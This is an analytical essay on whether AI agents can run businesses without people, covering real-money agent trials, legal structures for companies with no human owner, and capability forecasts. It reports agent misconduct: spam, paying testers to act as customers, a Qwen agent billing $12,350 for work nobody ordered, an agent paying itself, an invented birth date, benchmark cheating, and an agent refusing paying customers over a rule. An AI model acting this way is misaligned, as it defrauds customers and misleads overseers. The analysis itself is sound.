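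It could not reach many people. It struggled to control a browser, so it could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a website for new products, and login errors stopped it from buying advertisements from Apple and Meta. The founder of a support group for patients with irritable bowel syndrome gave it permission to post on the group's forum, but a bot check blocked it. It then asked him to post the message himself, and he agreed.

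As the deadline approached, Saul's methods got worse. It sent a stream of unwanted emails to people who had tested the app. It arranged a $99.50 campaign with a user-testing service that would have given 50 testers an incentive to pay for GutCheck, in effect paying people to be customers. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting with a discounted plan at $4.99 a year and ending with a free app. GutCheck finished the day with 66 users and no new revenue.

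Saul's six price changes in half a day are weak evidence of the flexibility that test 2 requires, because Saul had no sales to learn from and Bottleneck Labs attributed the cuts to the deadline. Making the app free also gave up revenue to get more installations.

Some failures were not the agent's fault. The bank's system for issuing virtual cards did not work, for example, and Bottleneck Labs had not tested it enough beforehand. Saul was responsible for others. It never detected that its browser had used up the computer's memory, and the resulting crash delayed it by three hours.

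Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 5, 2026) describes a larger trial that does bear on test 3. Seven agents, each running on a different model, received $300, a Mac mini, a bank account, a Stripe account and an email address. They were told to make as much money as they could. They had 72 hours and chose their own businesses.

All three of the businesses that Bottleneck Labs describes most fully were services that a language model can perform by itself:

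- An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered paid audits of software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.
- One running on Grok 4.5 rewrote CVs for job seekers.
- One running on GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair a company's landing page within 48 hours.

The choices make sense for an agent with $300 and no staff. But anyone with the same model could offer the same service, and some customers could ask a chatbot directly, which the last MMM-Bench rule was meant to exclude.

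The seven agents sent 2,797 emails in total. The Grok agent collected job seekers' addresses from public threads on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and emailed them so often that one of them started a public thread to ask who else was getting the messages. The agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 messages and got no replies. Most of the agents spent most of their time asleep, waiting for something to happen, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight.

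The trial produced no revenue apart from $5 that the Grok agent paid itself. This result is better evidence about the agents' marketing than about their products, because the advertisements they bought appeared only 76 times and only 11 genuine visitors reached their websites. Even if each visitor had had a 4% chance of buying, as at a typical shop, there would still have been a 64% chance of no sales.

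The Qwen agent's code audits may have had some value. The agent persuaded one programmer to recommend them publicly in return for a free audit. He wrote that he had found his audit useful, but it did not lead to a paid one.

### A change of business model that was fraud

The Qwen agent had been sending people free reports and offering to sell them a fuller audit. When email providers began to block its messages, it instead sent 50 invoices through Stripe, for between $49 and $599 each, to people who had ordered nothing. The invoices totaled $12,350 for work it had not done. The Grok agent, which had also reached its email limit, sent invoices for another $81. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled all the invoices before anyone's payment counted as revenue.

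The Qwen agent called this a pivot, and it was one by the wording of test 2. The agent switched from asking people to buy to billing people who had not bought, in response to evidence that its old method had stopped working. It considered whether the invoices were too aggressive, but decided they were legitimate because the recipients had already received a free audit.

But the agent was responding to evidence about delivery. Stripe sends its own emails to the people it bills, so invoices got around the limit on the agent's messages. The agent had no evidence that customers wanted to pay in a new way, or wanted the audits at all. A program that looks for any change that brings in money will find fraud among the options, and fraud may at first look best if the program is scored only on its bank balance. MMM-Bench ruled out some of this fraud by banning unsolicited messages. Its agents still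 found customers, making 12 real sales with real advertising budgets and newer models.

### The cost of the model

Bottleneck Labs published the cost of its agents' model time, which MMM-Bench does not. Its seven agents used about $2,800 worth in 72 hours, or $400 each, though most of them slept for much of it. They spent only $360 on everything else. In model time alone, each agent's three days cost about half as much as GPT-6 Astra's whole simulated year in Vending-Bench 2. A real company can be far more expensive to run than a simulated one because the agent has to navigate websites, forms and a whole computer. The seven agents read 274 million tokens, or fragments of text, during the run.

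If each of Fable's MMM-Bench companies had also cost $400 to run, the average loss would have been about $600 instead of $203. To break even, Fable would have needed to sell to 9% of the people who clicked, more than twice the typical rate for a human-run shop. The $400 is only a rough guide, since the models and the software around them differed. A more efficient agent might cost a tenth as much, which would lower the break-even rate to about 4.7%, a rate a good shop could reach.

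All 15 companies would fail test 4 even if the model had cost nothing. The agents could not bring in more than they spent. The trial is still the closest attempt at the test so far in one respect, because the agents made the business decisions themselves, whereas people approved purchases or set the direction in most earlier trials.

### Agents for sale

Polsia and NanoCorp already sell subscriptions to agents that run small businesses. Automaton is closer to the original 2011 idea for StorJ, a self-funding storage program. Automaton's agents may edit their own code and copy themselves, and they stop when their money runs out.

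For platforms like Polsia and NanoCorp, the fees users pay the platform should be distinguished from the money the users' businesses earn. If 1,000 people each pay a platform $50 a month, it takes in $600,000 a year even if none of their businesses ever sells anything. That would show that many people want to own an autonomous business, but not that such businesses earn money from outside customers. The platform itself is also a company run by people.

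Sales figures need checking too. The Grok agent's $5 payment to itself and Saul's subsidised testers would both have looked like sales in careless accounts. Useful accounts would include only payments from people with no connection to the owner, the agent or the platform, and would subtract refunds, advertising and the cost of the model.

They would also have to cover every business on the platform. Same Day Funeral Programs had the worst result of the 15, but it took in $338 over 77 hours, a rate of about $38,000 a year. Someone who saw only that figure might think the company was a modest success.

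Automaton's stopping rule comes closer to a reliable measure, because an agent that can't cover its costs stops running, provided nobody adds to its funds. An agent that started with $1,000 and lost money as fast as Fable's average company would last about 16 days. If its model also cost $400 every three days, it would last about five. Surviving for a few weeks would then be better evidence of a large first deposit than of a good business. Copying itself wouldn't help such an agent, because two copies of a company that loses $200 would lose $400.

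Editing its own code could help the agent, but it would need to find out which edits worked. Suppose it rewrote its sales page and the conversion rate rose from 1.7% to 4%, enough to remove nearly all of Fable's loss. Detecting even that large an improvement by the usual statistical standards would take about 820 visitors for each version of the page. At $2.64 a visitor, the comparison would cost about $4,300, more than four times the agent's starting money. Unless it found cheaper visitors, it would have to keep most of its edits without good evidence that they worked.

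## Whether the law and the banks allow a company without people

The law treats a program as property, so even a profitable one can't hold a bank account, sign a lease or sue a customer who doesn't pay. A company can do all of these things, and in the trials with real shops, people supplied the company. Andon Labs, for instance, signed the lease for its San Francisco boutique and employs the staff. The older idea of software that nobody owns requires a company with no human owner, and legal scholars disagree about whether such a company can exist.

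### Two companies that own each other

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, proposed a way to build one under existing American law. It uses the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners (called members) do not normally have to pay its debts. LoPucki quotes the steps:

1. A person forms two LLCs, A and B. Both have the same operating agreement, the contract that lays down how a company is run, and it puts a program in control.
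2. The person makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
3. The person withdraws from both, which leaves each company as the only member of the other.

The program makes the decisions and the operating agreement gives them legal force, so the program never becomes a legal person. Bayern's *Autonomous Organizations* describes the software as "inhabiting" the company. The method works however clever the program is, because it requires only that outsiders can verify the system's state. Bayern compares the method to a trust, in which a dead person's written instructions bind the people who carry them out.

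Bayern also says that a company might remove the human to make a promise believable. A book publisher might hand the licensing of its authors' work to an independent program so that the authors know the publisher cannot interfere. A firm with a person in charge can correct more mistakes, but it can also break its promises. The drawback of using a program is that nobody can repair it if the market changes, and Bayern lists a program becoming outdated among the risks.

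Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, objected in 2017 that an LLC without members can last only briefly. Under the uniform act that many states have copied, for example, a company generally dissolves after 90 days without a member. LoPucki agreed that Bayern's claims about memberless companies were questionable. But the objection does not apply to the pair, because A and B each have a member throughout. A judge could still decide that two companies owning each other in a circle are a sham.

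Bayern thought the trick would not work for corporations because their boards must consist of human beings. LoPucki found that in Delaware, where many American companies register, this is only a default rule that a company's founding certificate can change. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate says that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it. Delaware accepted the filing, which is fair evidence that one company can manage another there, but doesn't show whether a court would uphold a company with no person anywhere behind it.

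A pair of corporations would also need to guard against later ownership claims by a founder or a founder's creditors, because some courts have treated founders as the owners of a corporation that has issued no shares. LoPucki's solution is to have a third company act as the founder, give up its rights and then dissolve.

### How much the missing person matters

Bayern sees little added danger in a company without people. He doubts that a malicious AI would take over the world by buying houses. He also argues that a program can already do nearly everything a company can if one person agrees to lend it a company and follow its decisions, so removing that person gives the program hardly any new powers.

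LoPucki replied that the person matters even if they do nothing, because the authorities can threaten them with prison, and friends and colleagues can put pressure on them. Neither works on a program, and it may go further than any human owner would. A program can also copy itself to run another company, which cost as little as $70 to form in some places in 2018. By contrast, a human-run firm has to find and motivate another manager or leave the same person in charge of every new company.

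Copying would also help a program survive changes in the law. LoPucki imagines a program with a copy in each of ten jurisdictions, each of which has a 90% chance of banning such companies. On average, one copy survives. But if the ten decisions are independent, there is a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that all ten bans pass, and that chance would be higher if governments watched each other's mistakes.

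Both arguments are partly right. Bayern's comparison holds for a law-abiding shop, where the lack of an owner changes very little, but it matters when something goes wrong and a court needs somebody who can stop the program. LoPucki worries most about crime, where he expects such companies to have the largest advantage over human competitors.

### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's government has proposed explicitly legalizing companies without people. According to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, it sent Congress a bill to overhaul the country's companies law on May 29, 2026. President Javier Milei presented the idea in the Financial Times on June 4. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* describes the central proposal as a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional.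 Milei argued that without limited liability, nobody would launch AI that acts on its own judgement in unpredictable conditions.

One motive was revenue. The deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, hoped that such firms would register in Argentina and bring in money, El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* reports. LoPucki had predicted that jurisdictions would compete for such firms. A company can usually trade elsewhere under the company law of the place where it is registered, and Delaware got more than a quarter of its budget from company fees in 2004.

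The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that AI executives don't have to fear prison, according to the Buenos Aires Times (2026). Milei's reply, *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Presidencia de la Nación, 2026), argues that if AI firms are riskier, their victims have more need of a company whose assets a court can seize. It adds that if bankruptcy is like death to an AI, as Harari had also suggested, AI firms should be more careful than human executives, who risk only prison.

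The first argument depends on how much the company owns. If an autonomous firm with $1,000 in the bank causes $50,000 of damage, the victim can recover at most $1,000 from the firm, and limited liability may protect whoever launched it, even if they could pay more. Compulsory insurance would help, but it would add to the firm's costs.

LoPucki had already answered the second argument, arguing that a program has reason to preserve itself only as far as that serves its goal, and that the bankruptcy of one copy matters little if a hundred others keep operating. The trials with real money provide examples for both sides. GPT-6.2 Astra turned away paying customers to avoid breaking a rule, while the Qwen agent billed people who had ordered nothing.

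*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that Argentine senators raised concerns in June about liability, money laundering and jobs. The government backed down on August 19, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need someone responsible for them, according to *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (iProfesional, 2026).

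The wording was not yet final. iProfesional reports that the responsible party could be a natural or a legal person, and a company is a legal person. If the final text required nothing more, two automated companies might take responsibility for each other, like Bayern's pair. But Bullrich also promised that human beings would be in control, which would rule that out.

The bill is not among the eleven items the government has put before Congress for December, listed in La Arena's *El Gobierno oficializó el llamado a Sesiones Extraordinarias* (2026), so a vote this year is unlikely. If the bill passes with the change Bullrich described, Argentina will have a law for highly automated companies that still have a human responsible for them.

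### Personhood bans and ownership registers

Some American states have instead passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals and features of the landscape. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws probably do not stop Bayern's pair, because the legal persons in it are two ordinary LLCs, not the program. To ban the pair, a law would have to restrict who may run a company. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in 2025, would do this by barring AI systems from serving as company directors, officers or managers.

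Every British company must have at least one director who is a natural person, and since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity to the registrar of companies.

A government cannot enforce a rule like that if it does not know who controls a company. In 2018 LoPucki complained that most American states sold companies without asking who owned them, and he thought a federal disclosure bill was unlikely to pass. Congress passed one in 2021, the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to tell the US Treasury which people owned or controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report. An American pair could therefore exist without any government office learning that no human owned or controlled it.

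### What the bank and the tax office ask

Banks require more information than company registers do. When a company first opens an account, US rules require the bank to identify every individual who owns at least 25% of it, and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it. Bayern's two companies own each other, so the bank would find no individual owners, but it would still have to identify someone in the second role.

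LoPucki thought hired people could open the accounts. A hired person can deliver the papers, but someone with no real authority could not truthfully be named as the person in control. A general manager with real duties could be named, but would then make some of the decisions, so the arrangement would fail test 4.

The US tax office also requires a private company to name an individual as its "responsible party" when it applies for an employer identification number, which it generally needs to hire staff and which banks commonly request. By default, US income tax treats an LLC with one member as part of its owner. Since A and B own each other, A's profits belong to B, whose profits belong to A, and the rule never identifies a taxpayer. Either company could avoid this by choosing to be taxed as a corporation, but a person would have to sign the form.

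By using Bitcoin, the program could operate without a bank, as the designers of StorJ intended. The company would still owe taxes, and the program could deal only with customers and suppliers willing to use Bitcoin.

Contract law is a smaller obstacle for a company without people than finding others willing to sign with it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can make a binding contract even if no person reviews it. The contract must still bind a person or company, but an LLC qualifies. However, landlords often want a personal guarantee from a new firm's owner, and many websites ask for a birth date. In Andon Labs' trial, one agent made up a birth date and another refused to give a false one.

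LoPucki noted that someone could discover at any time that a program's human identity is fake, whereas a program could lawfully use a company as its identity. The program loses that advantage wherever it has to identify the human behind the company on a form.

### Why a licence is harder to change than a price

An online shop can change a price in a second and change it back if sales fall. Entering another industry may require permission first, and what a licence demands of people varies widely:

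- **Food.** The US Food and Drug Administration's model code, on which most states base their rules, requires a restaurant to have a person in charge on the premises whenever it is open. An employee can do this, so a program could hire its way in.
- **Finance.** A firm that transfers customers' money needs a licence in almost every state, and regulators check the backgrounds of the people who control it. An employee without control is not enough.
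- **Medicine.** States license individual doctors, who must use their own judgement, and many states forbid companies owned by non-doctors to practise medicine at all. A program could do the accounts, but a doctor would have to make the medical decisions.

A licence for one of these industries does not cover the others, and often isn't valid in another state. The application fee is lost if the business fails, and waiting for the licence delays the first evidence of whether anyone wants the product.

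This makes exploration much more expensive. The agent in the earlier example had $1,000, enough for five $200 attempts, and needed $4,000 from each success to break even. If every attempt also needs a $500 licence, the agent can afford only one attempt, and each success has to bring in $14,000.

The agents that chose their own businesses picked work such as code audits, CVs and funeral programmes, which needs no professional licence. Many other trades don't need one either, so licensing does not prevent a program from passing test 3. But licensing does rule out much of the stronger claim that software could enter any industry that looks profitable.

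### What one cooperating person can fix

One willing adult removes most of these barriers for an ordinary business that needs no license. That person can own an LLC, open the account, appear on the tax forms and accept a website's terms without Bayern's pair or a new law. They can also leave every business decision to the program, as test 4 requires.

The arrangement is honest only if the owner has real authority, because the bank and the tax office ask who controls the company. An owner with that authority can dismiss the program, spend its earnings or sell the company. LoPucki's definition of an algorithmic entity requires that no human can still change the program, so such a company does not qualify. The law therefore allows a business to run without human decisions, but makes it much harder to operate one in which no human can intervene.

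A single cooperating person helps less in licensed industries. An owner with a clean record may satisfy a financial regulator, but only a doctor can fill the doctor's role, and a program that moved from medicine into law would then need a lawyer. The doctor or lawyer also has to do part of the thinking, so a company that gets its licence this way is less autonomous.

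## Forecasts and trends: how far off

Forecasters rarely predict when AI will run a company. Most predict when AI will have an ability that such a company would need. The two best-known predictions about business itself came from the heads of AI companies.

### Two predictions about business

In July 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, proposed a test of machine intelligence in an essay for MIT Technology Review. An AI would get $100,000 and have to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It would design the product, deal with manufacturers and run the marketing, though a person could still open the bank account, sign the contracts and approve some steps. Suleyman thought this might be as little as two years away. In January 2024 he said that AI would be able to act as an entrepreneur before the end of the decade.

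Two years later, in the summer of 2025, none of Andon Labs' seven office vending machines was making a meaningful profit. Luna, the agent that runs Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, started with $100,000 in April 2026, and its makers doubted that it would make any profit within three months. An agent has matched the return Suleyman asked for only in simulation, where GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its starting money by 14 in E-Commerce Bench.

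Few human shopkeepers could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months either, so an agent that fails the test might still be able to cover its costs. In other respects the test is easier than the four used here. A person has already chosen online retail, so passing it would not satisfy test 3, and a person may approve the agent's decisions, which test 4 does not allow.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the second prediction in May 2025. Asked when a company with one human employee would be worth a billion dollars, he said 2026, with 70–80% confidence. In *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, the management scholar Davis (2026) still described such a company as a future prospect in March 2026. Even if one appears before the end of the year, it will be weak evidence for the older claim, because a valuation reflects what investors expect, not what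 the company earns, and the one employee would presumably make the important decisions.

Davis thinks companies with no employees will eventually exist, but gives no date. He expects them to grow out of existing practice. The delivery company DoorDash has 23,700 employees and eight million couriers who are not employees, and its software already assigns the couriers' deliveries and pays them. A large firm could remove its remaining staff gradually while keeping its customers, so its software would not have to find new ones, the problem that made most of the start-ups run by agents fail. But a firm with no employees can still have owners who decide everything.

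### What the AI forecasts actually date

Several forecasters moved their dates forward in November 2026, after METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate. Within a week, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's. Nextgov/FCW reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had changed its forecast. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a more sceptical view in a debate that Patel published on November 27. OpenAI had announced its own target in October 2025.

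| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would choose over a team of the best people without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028, previously 2031 |
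| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The table has no forecast of when an AI will run a business profitably. An automated AI researcher could arrive while agents still run shops badly, because research at an AI company gives much faster feedback than retail does. The second row is the closest to such a forecast, because an AI that beat top experts at virtually all tasks would also beat them at choosing products and finding customers.

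Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that they could fully take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The survey predates nearly all the evidence on agents, but the gap is still a reason not to compare forecasts that are worded differently.

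Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate as their main evidence. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate, AI's share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways. A straight line through recent gains in research judgement gives July or September 2027, and the growth in employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs in which AI had raised the pace 1.7-fold by November 2026, gives a median of February 2027.

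The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them draw on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot check the most important input. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at under 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or the new estimate is too high, and Lifland and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about what went wrong. When they estimate dates, they also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although they call for a slowdown.

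Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI better than any human expert. So he does not rule out the AI Futures dates, but he expects it to be much longer before machines do everything.

Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra underestimated progress. In January 2026, Cotra expected that by the end of the year the best model would have an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March,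 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, as Cotra (2026) acknowledged in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and by November the best models were managing tasks that take a person about a working week.

### Measuring ability by the length of a task

Cotra's forecast used METR's time horizon, which many forecasts of AI rest on. Kwa and colleagues (2025) define it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long an expert takes over each task, has the model attempt all of them, and fits a curve that relates success to length. In a simple form, the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

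1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes in early 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which describes METR's November 2026 update, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with seven months from 2019 to early 2025. The two horizons are consistent with that rate, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours in roughly 19 months takes 5.6 doublings, or one every three and a half months.

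The doubling time of the time horizon is more certain than its length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

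Some doublings can also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early progress was easier than it looked, but this cannot explain the speed of recent progress, because every doubling since Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place above 30 minutes.

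A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 5.6 doublings from a working week. Models would reach that length in mid-2028 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if each takes seven. Reaching it would not establish that an AI can run a company for a year. Even for programming, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite one would. The question is harder still for a shop, because it has no finished state against which to judge the agent's work.

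### Why long software tasks may not carry over to business

METR's original tasks all involved software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other domains and found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were dozens of times shorter than those for software. Models have improved since, but Saul, the agent that tried to market an iPhone app in July 2026, still wasted much of its day trying to use a browser.

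According to Faisal, the November update added tasks that a computer can't mark. In one, models had to design a test of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. A year earlier, every model had fallen clearly short. Deciding what to sell is more like that task than like fixing a bug. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

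Agents' task horizons are also much shorter in real work at AI companies than on the benchmark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that agents complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's chart for models of the same ability were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

The rates OpenAI has published for tasks its researchers delegate allow a rough check on Naam. In October the agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. Treating these as tasks of three and six hours and fitting METR's curve to them gives the following horizons:

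| OpenAI's delegated tasks | Length completed half the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 54 minutes | About 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 21 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The October figure is close to Naam's. Between March and October, the task length at which agents have a 50% success rate more than doubled, but the length they finish reliably hardly changed. The second column is less certain, since it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those in the data, and researchers may have delegated different work in October.

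The first column matters more for a supervised firm, because a person can discard the failures. A firm without people depends on the second column, or on the agent's ability to catch its own mistakes. Such a firm can survive some mistakes, since one bad order rarely ruins a shop, but it has nobody else to stop the agent from repeating them.

Naam discusses several objections. Anthropic, which has published less data of this kind, may be well ahead of the other two companies. Some of the delegated tasks may be impossible. If one in ten is, an agent has to complete 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so the measured horizon would be too short. Neither seems likely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold, but both make its size uncertain.

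Cheating also makes horizons harder to measure. METR could not settle on one for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. Cheating can inflate profit too. If people had paid the Qwen agent's invoices for work it had not done, the agent would have had the highest bank balance in its trial.

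### Extending the vending-machine trend

Vending-Bench 2 measures business results directly by having an agent run a simulated vending machine for a year. The best average final balance rose from $5,478 in November 2025 to $15,515 in September 2026. Andon Labs thinks a good strategy would earn about $63,000.

The date at which models reach $63,000 depends on what one assumes stays constant:

1. **Percentage growth.** The score grew 2.83-fold in ten months, or 11% a month. It has to grow another 4.06-fold, which takes 13.5 months at that rate.
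2. **Dollar growth.** The score rose by $10,037 in ten months, or about $1,000 a month. The remaining $47,485 takes just over 47 months.

Andon Labs fits a straight line through all the record scores and gets a slower rise of $822 a month. Gemini 4 Carbon has since scored $16,484, and dating that score to late October changes the answers very little.

| What stays constant | From the September score | From the newer score |
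|---|---|---|
| Percentage growth | November 2027 | December 2027 |
| Dollars per month since November 2025 | August 2030 | September 2030 |
| Andon Labs' $822 a month | Mid-2031 | Mid-2031 |

So far the scores fit constant dollar growth better than constant percentage growth. The record rose by about $1,000 a month between November 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and at almost the same rate from then until September, while percentage growth fell from about 16% a month to 9%. At the percentage rate, the record should have been nearly $20,000 by early December. But the record jumps when a new model appears, and most of the top scores have margins of more than $1,000, so one strong model could make the earlier date plausible again.

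Little theory supports either assumption. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has units of equal size, so a straight line or an exponential on such a chart may reflect the measure more than the ability. For example, an agent may earn its first few thousand dollars by keeping the machine full, while most of the rest depends on bargaining wholesale prices down by half. Those later earnings could be much harder to achieve, or a single improvement in bargaining could deliver most of them at once.

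Earning $63,000 would show that an agent can buy, price and restock as well as Andon Labs thinks possible, but not that it can discover a market, because people chose the trade and the location, and customers come without advertising. MMM-Bench would be a far better basis for a forecast because its agents have to find their own customers, but Andon Labs has published only one round, which is not enough to show a trend.

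### When several abilities must arrive together

Software that rewrites itself, changes its business model, enters new industries and covers its own costs cannot exist until the last of those abilities is developed. For example, if an agent can edit itself usefully in 2027, change its business model well in 2028 and find profitable new markets in 2032, the full combination would exist from 2032.

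Forecasts come with probabilities, which makes the sum less simple. Suppose the chances of passing the four tests in a real business by the end of 2030 are 90%, 70%, 60% and 50%. If the four were independent, the chance of all of them together would be

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.19, or 19%.

But the four abilities are not independent. The same improved model that writes better code will probably also interpret sales figures better and waste less money on poor products. If any agent able to pass the hardest test could also pass the other three, the chance of all four would be 50%, the same as for the hardest alone and the highest it could be. The true figure for these inputs would probably lie between 19% and 50%, so multiplying would make the claim look much less likely than it is.

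The opposite mistake is to take the latest of the median dates as the date for the whole set of abilities. If two abilities are independent and each has an even chance of arriving by 2029, the chance of having both by then is one in four. The more loosely the abilities are linked, the later the combined date. Some abilities also make others harder to achieve, which could push the combined chance below the product of the separate chances. For example, an agent that thinks harder about new markets costs more to run.

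Legal change is more nearly independent of technical progress. Better models alone would not lead a legislature to allow a company that no person controls, and might make it less willing to do so. If software had a 40% chance of passing all four tests by 2030, and there were an independent 20% chance of a suitable law, the chance of both would be 8%.

Demonstrating the ability also takes time, because a company has to build one business, see it decline, start another and trade long enough to rule out luck. Even if a capable model came out in December 2027, a convincing result would be very unlikely before 2029.

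### Dates for weaker and stronger versions

The ranges below are judgements based on the forecasts and trends above, and they assume that nobody deliberately halts AI development.

| Version of the claim | Plausible range |
|---|---|
| An agent's edits to its own code measurably raise a real shop's later earnings | 2027–2028 |
| A group of small online businesses that agents chose and run covers all its costs, including the models | 2027–2030 |
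| An autonomous business leaves a shrinking market and makes a profit in another that it chose | 2029–2040 |
| Software moves freely between industries, including licensed ones, with no person able to intervene | After 2030, perhaps never |

The first version needs little or no progress in AI. Programs already make useful edits to themselves in coding, and Steve-001, the agent that runs three small software businesses, edits its own instructions. The first version still lacks a comparison with an unedited copy and enough customers to make the difference visible.

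For the second forecast, the early date follows Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business. The late date matches both Suleyman's end-of-the-decade date and the vending-machine trend in dollars. The forecast specifies a group of businesses because, with thousands of agents trying, a few will make money by luck. A repeat of MMM-Bench in which all 15 companies made a combined profit after paying for their models would be much stronger evidence than a single profitable business.

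The third version is the original claim in its ordinary form, in which a cooperating person is the legal owner but leaves the decisions to the software. Its range is wide because the forecasters disagree. If Lifland and colleagues are right about when AI will beat experts at virtually everything, 2029 is possible. Patel's date of 2030 would put the first convincing case in the early 2030s. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is the late end, although a business selling software or documents would not need machines that can do every job. Naam's figures are a reason to favour the later part of the range, because they suggest that reliability in real work is improving much more slowly than benchmark scores.

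AI forecasts are of little help in estimating when the fourth version will arrive. Even if the AI Futures dates are right, the rules on who may practise medicine, control a company that moves money or be responsible for a bank account would still have to change. Argentina's government dropped its proposal to allow companies without a responsible party less than three months after sending it to Congress.
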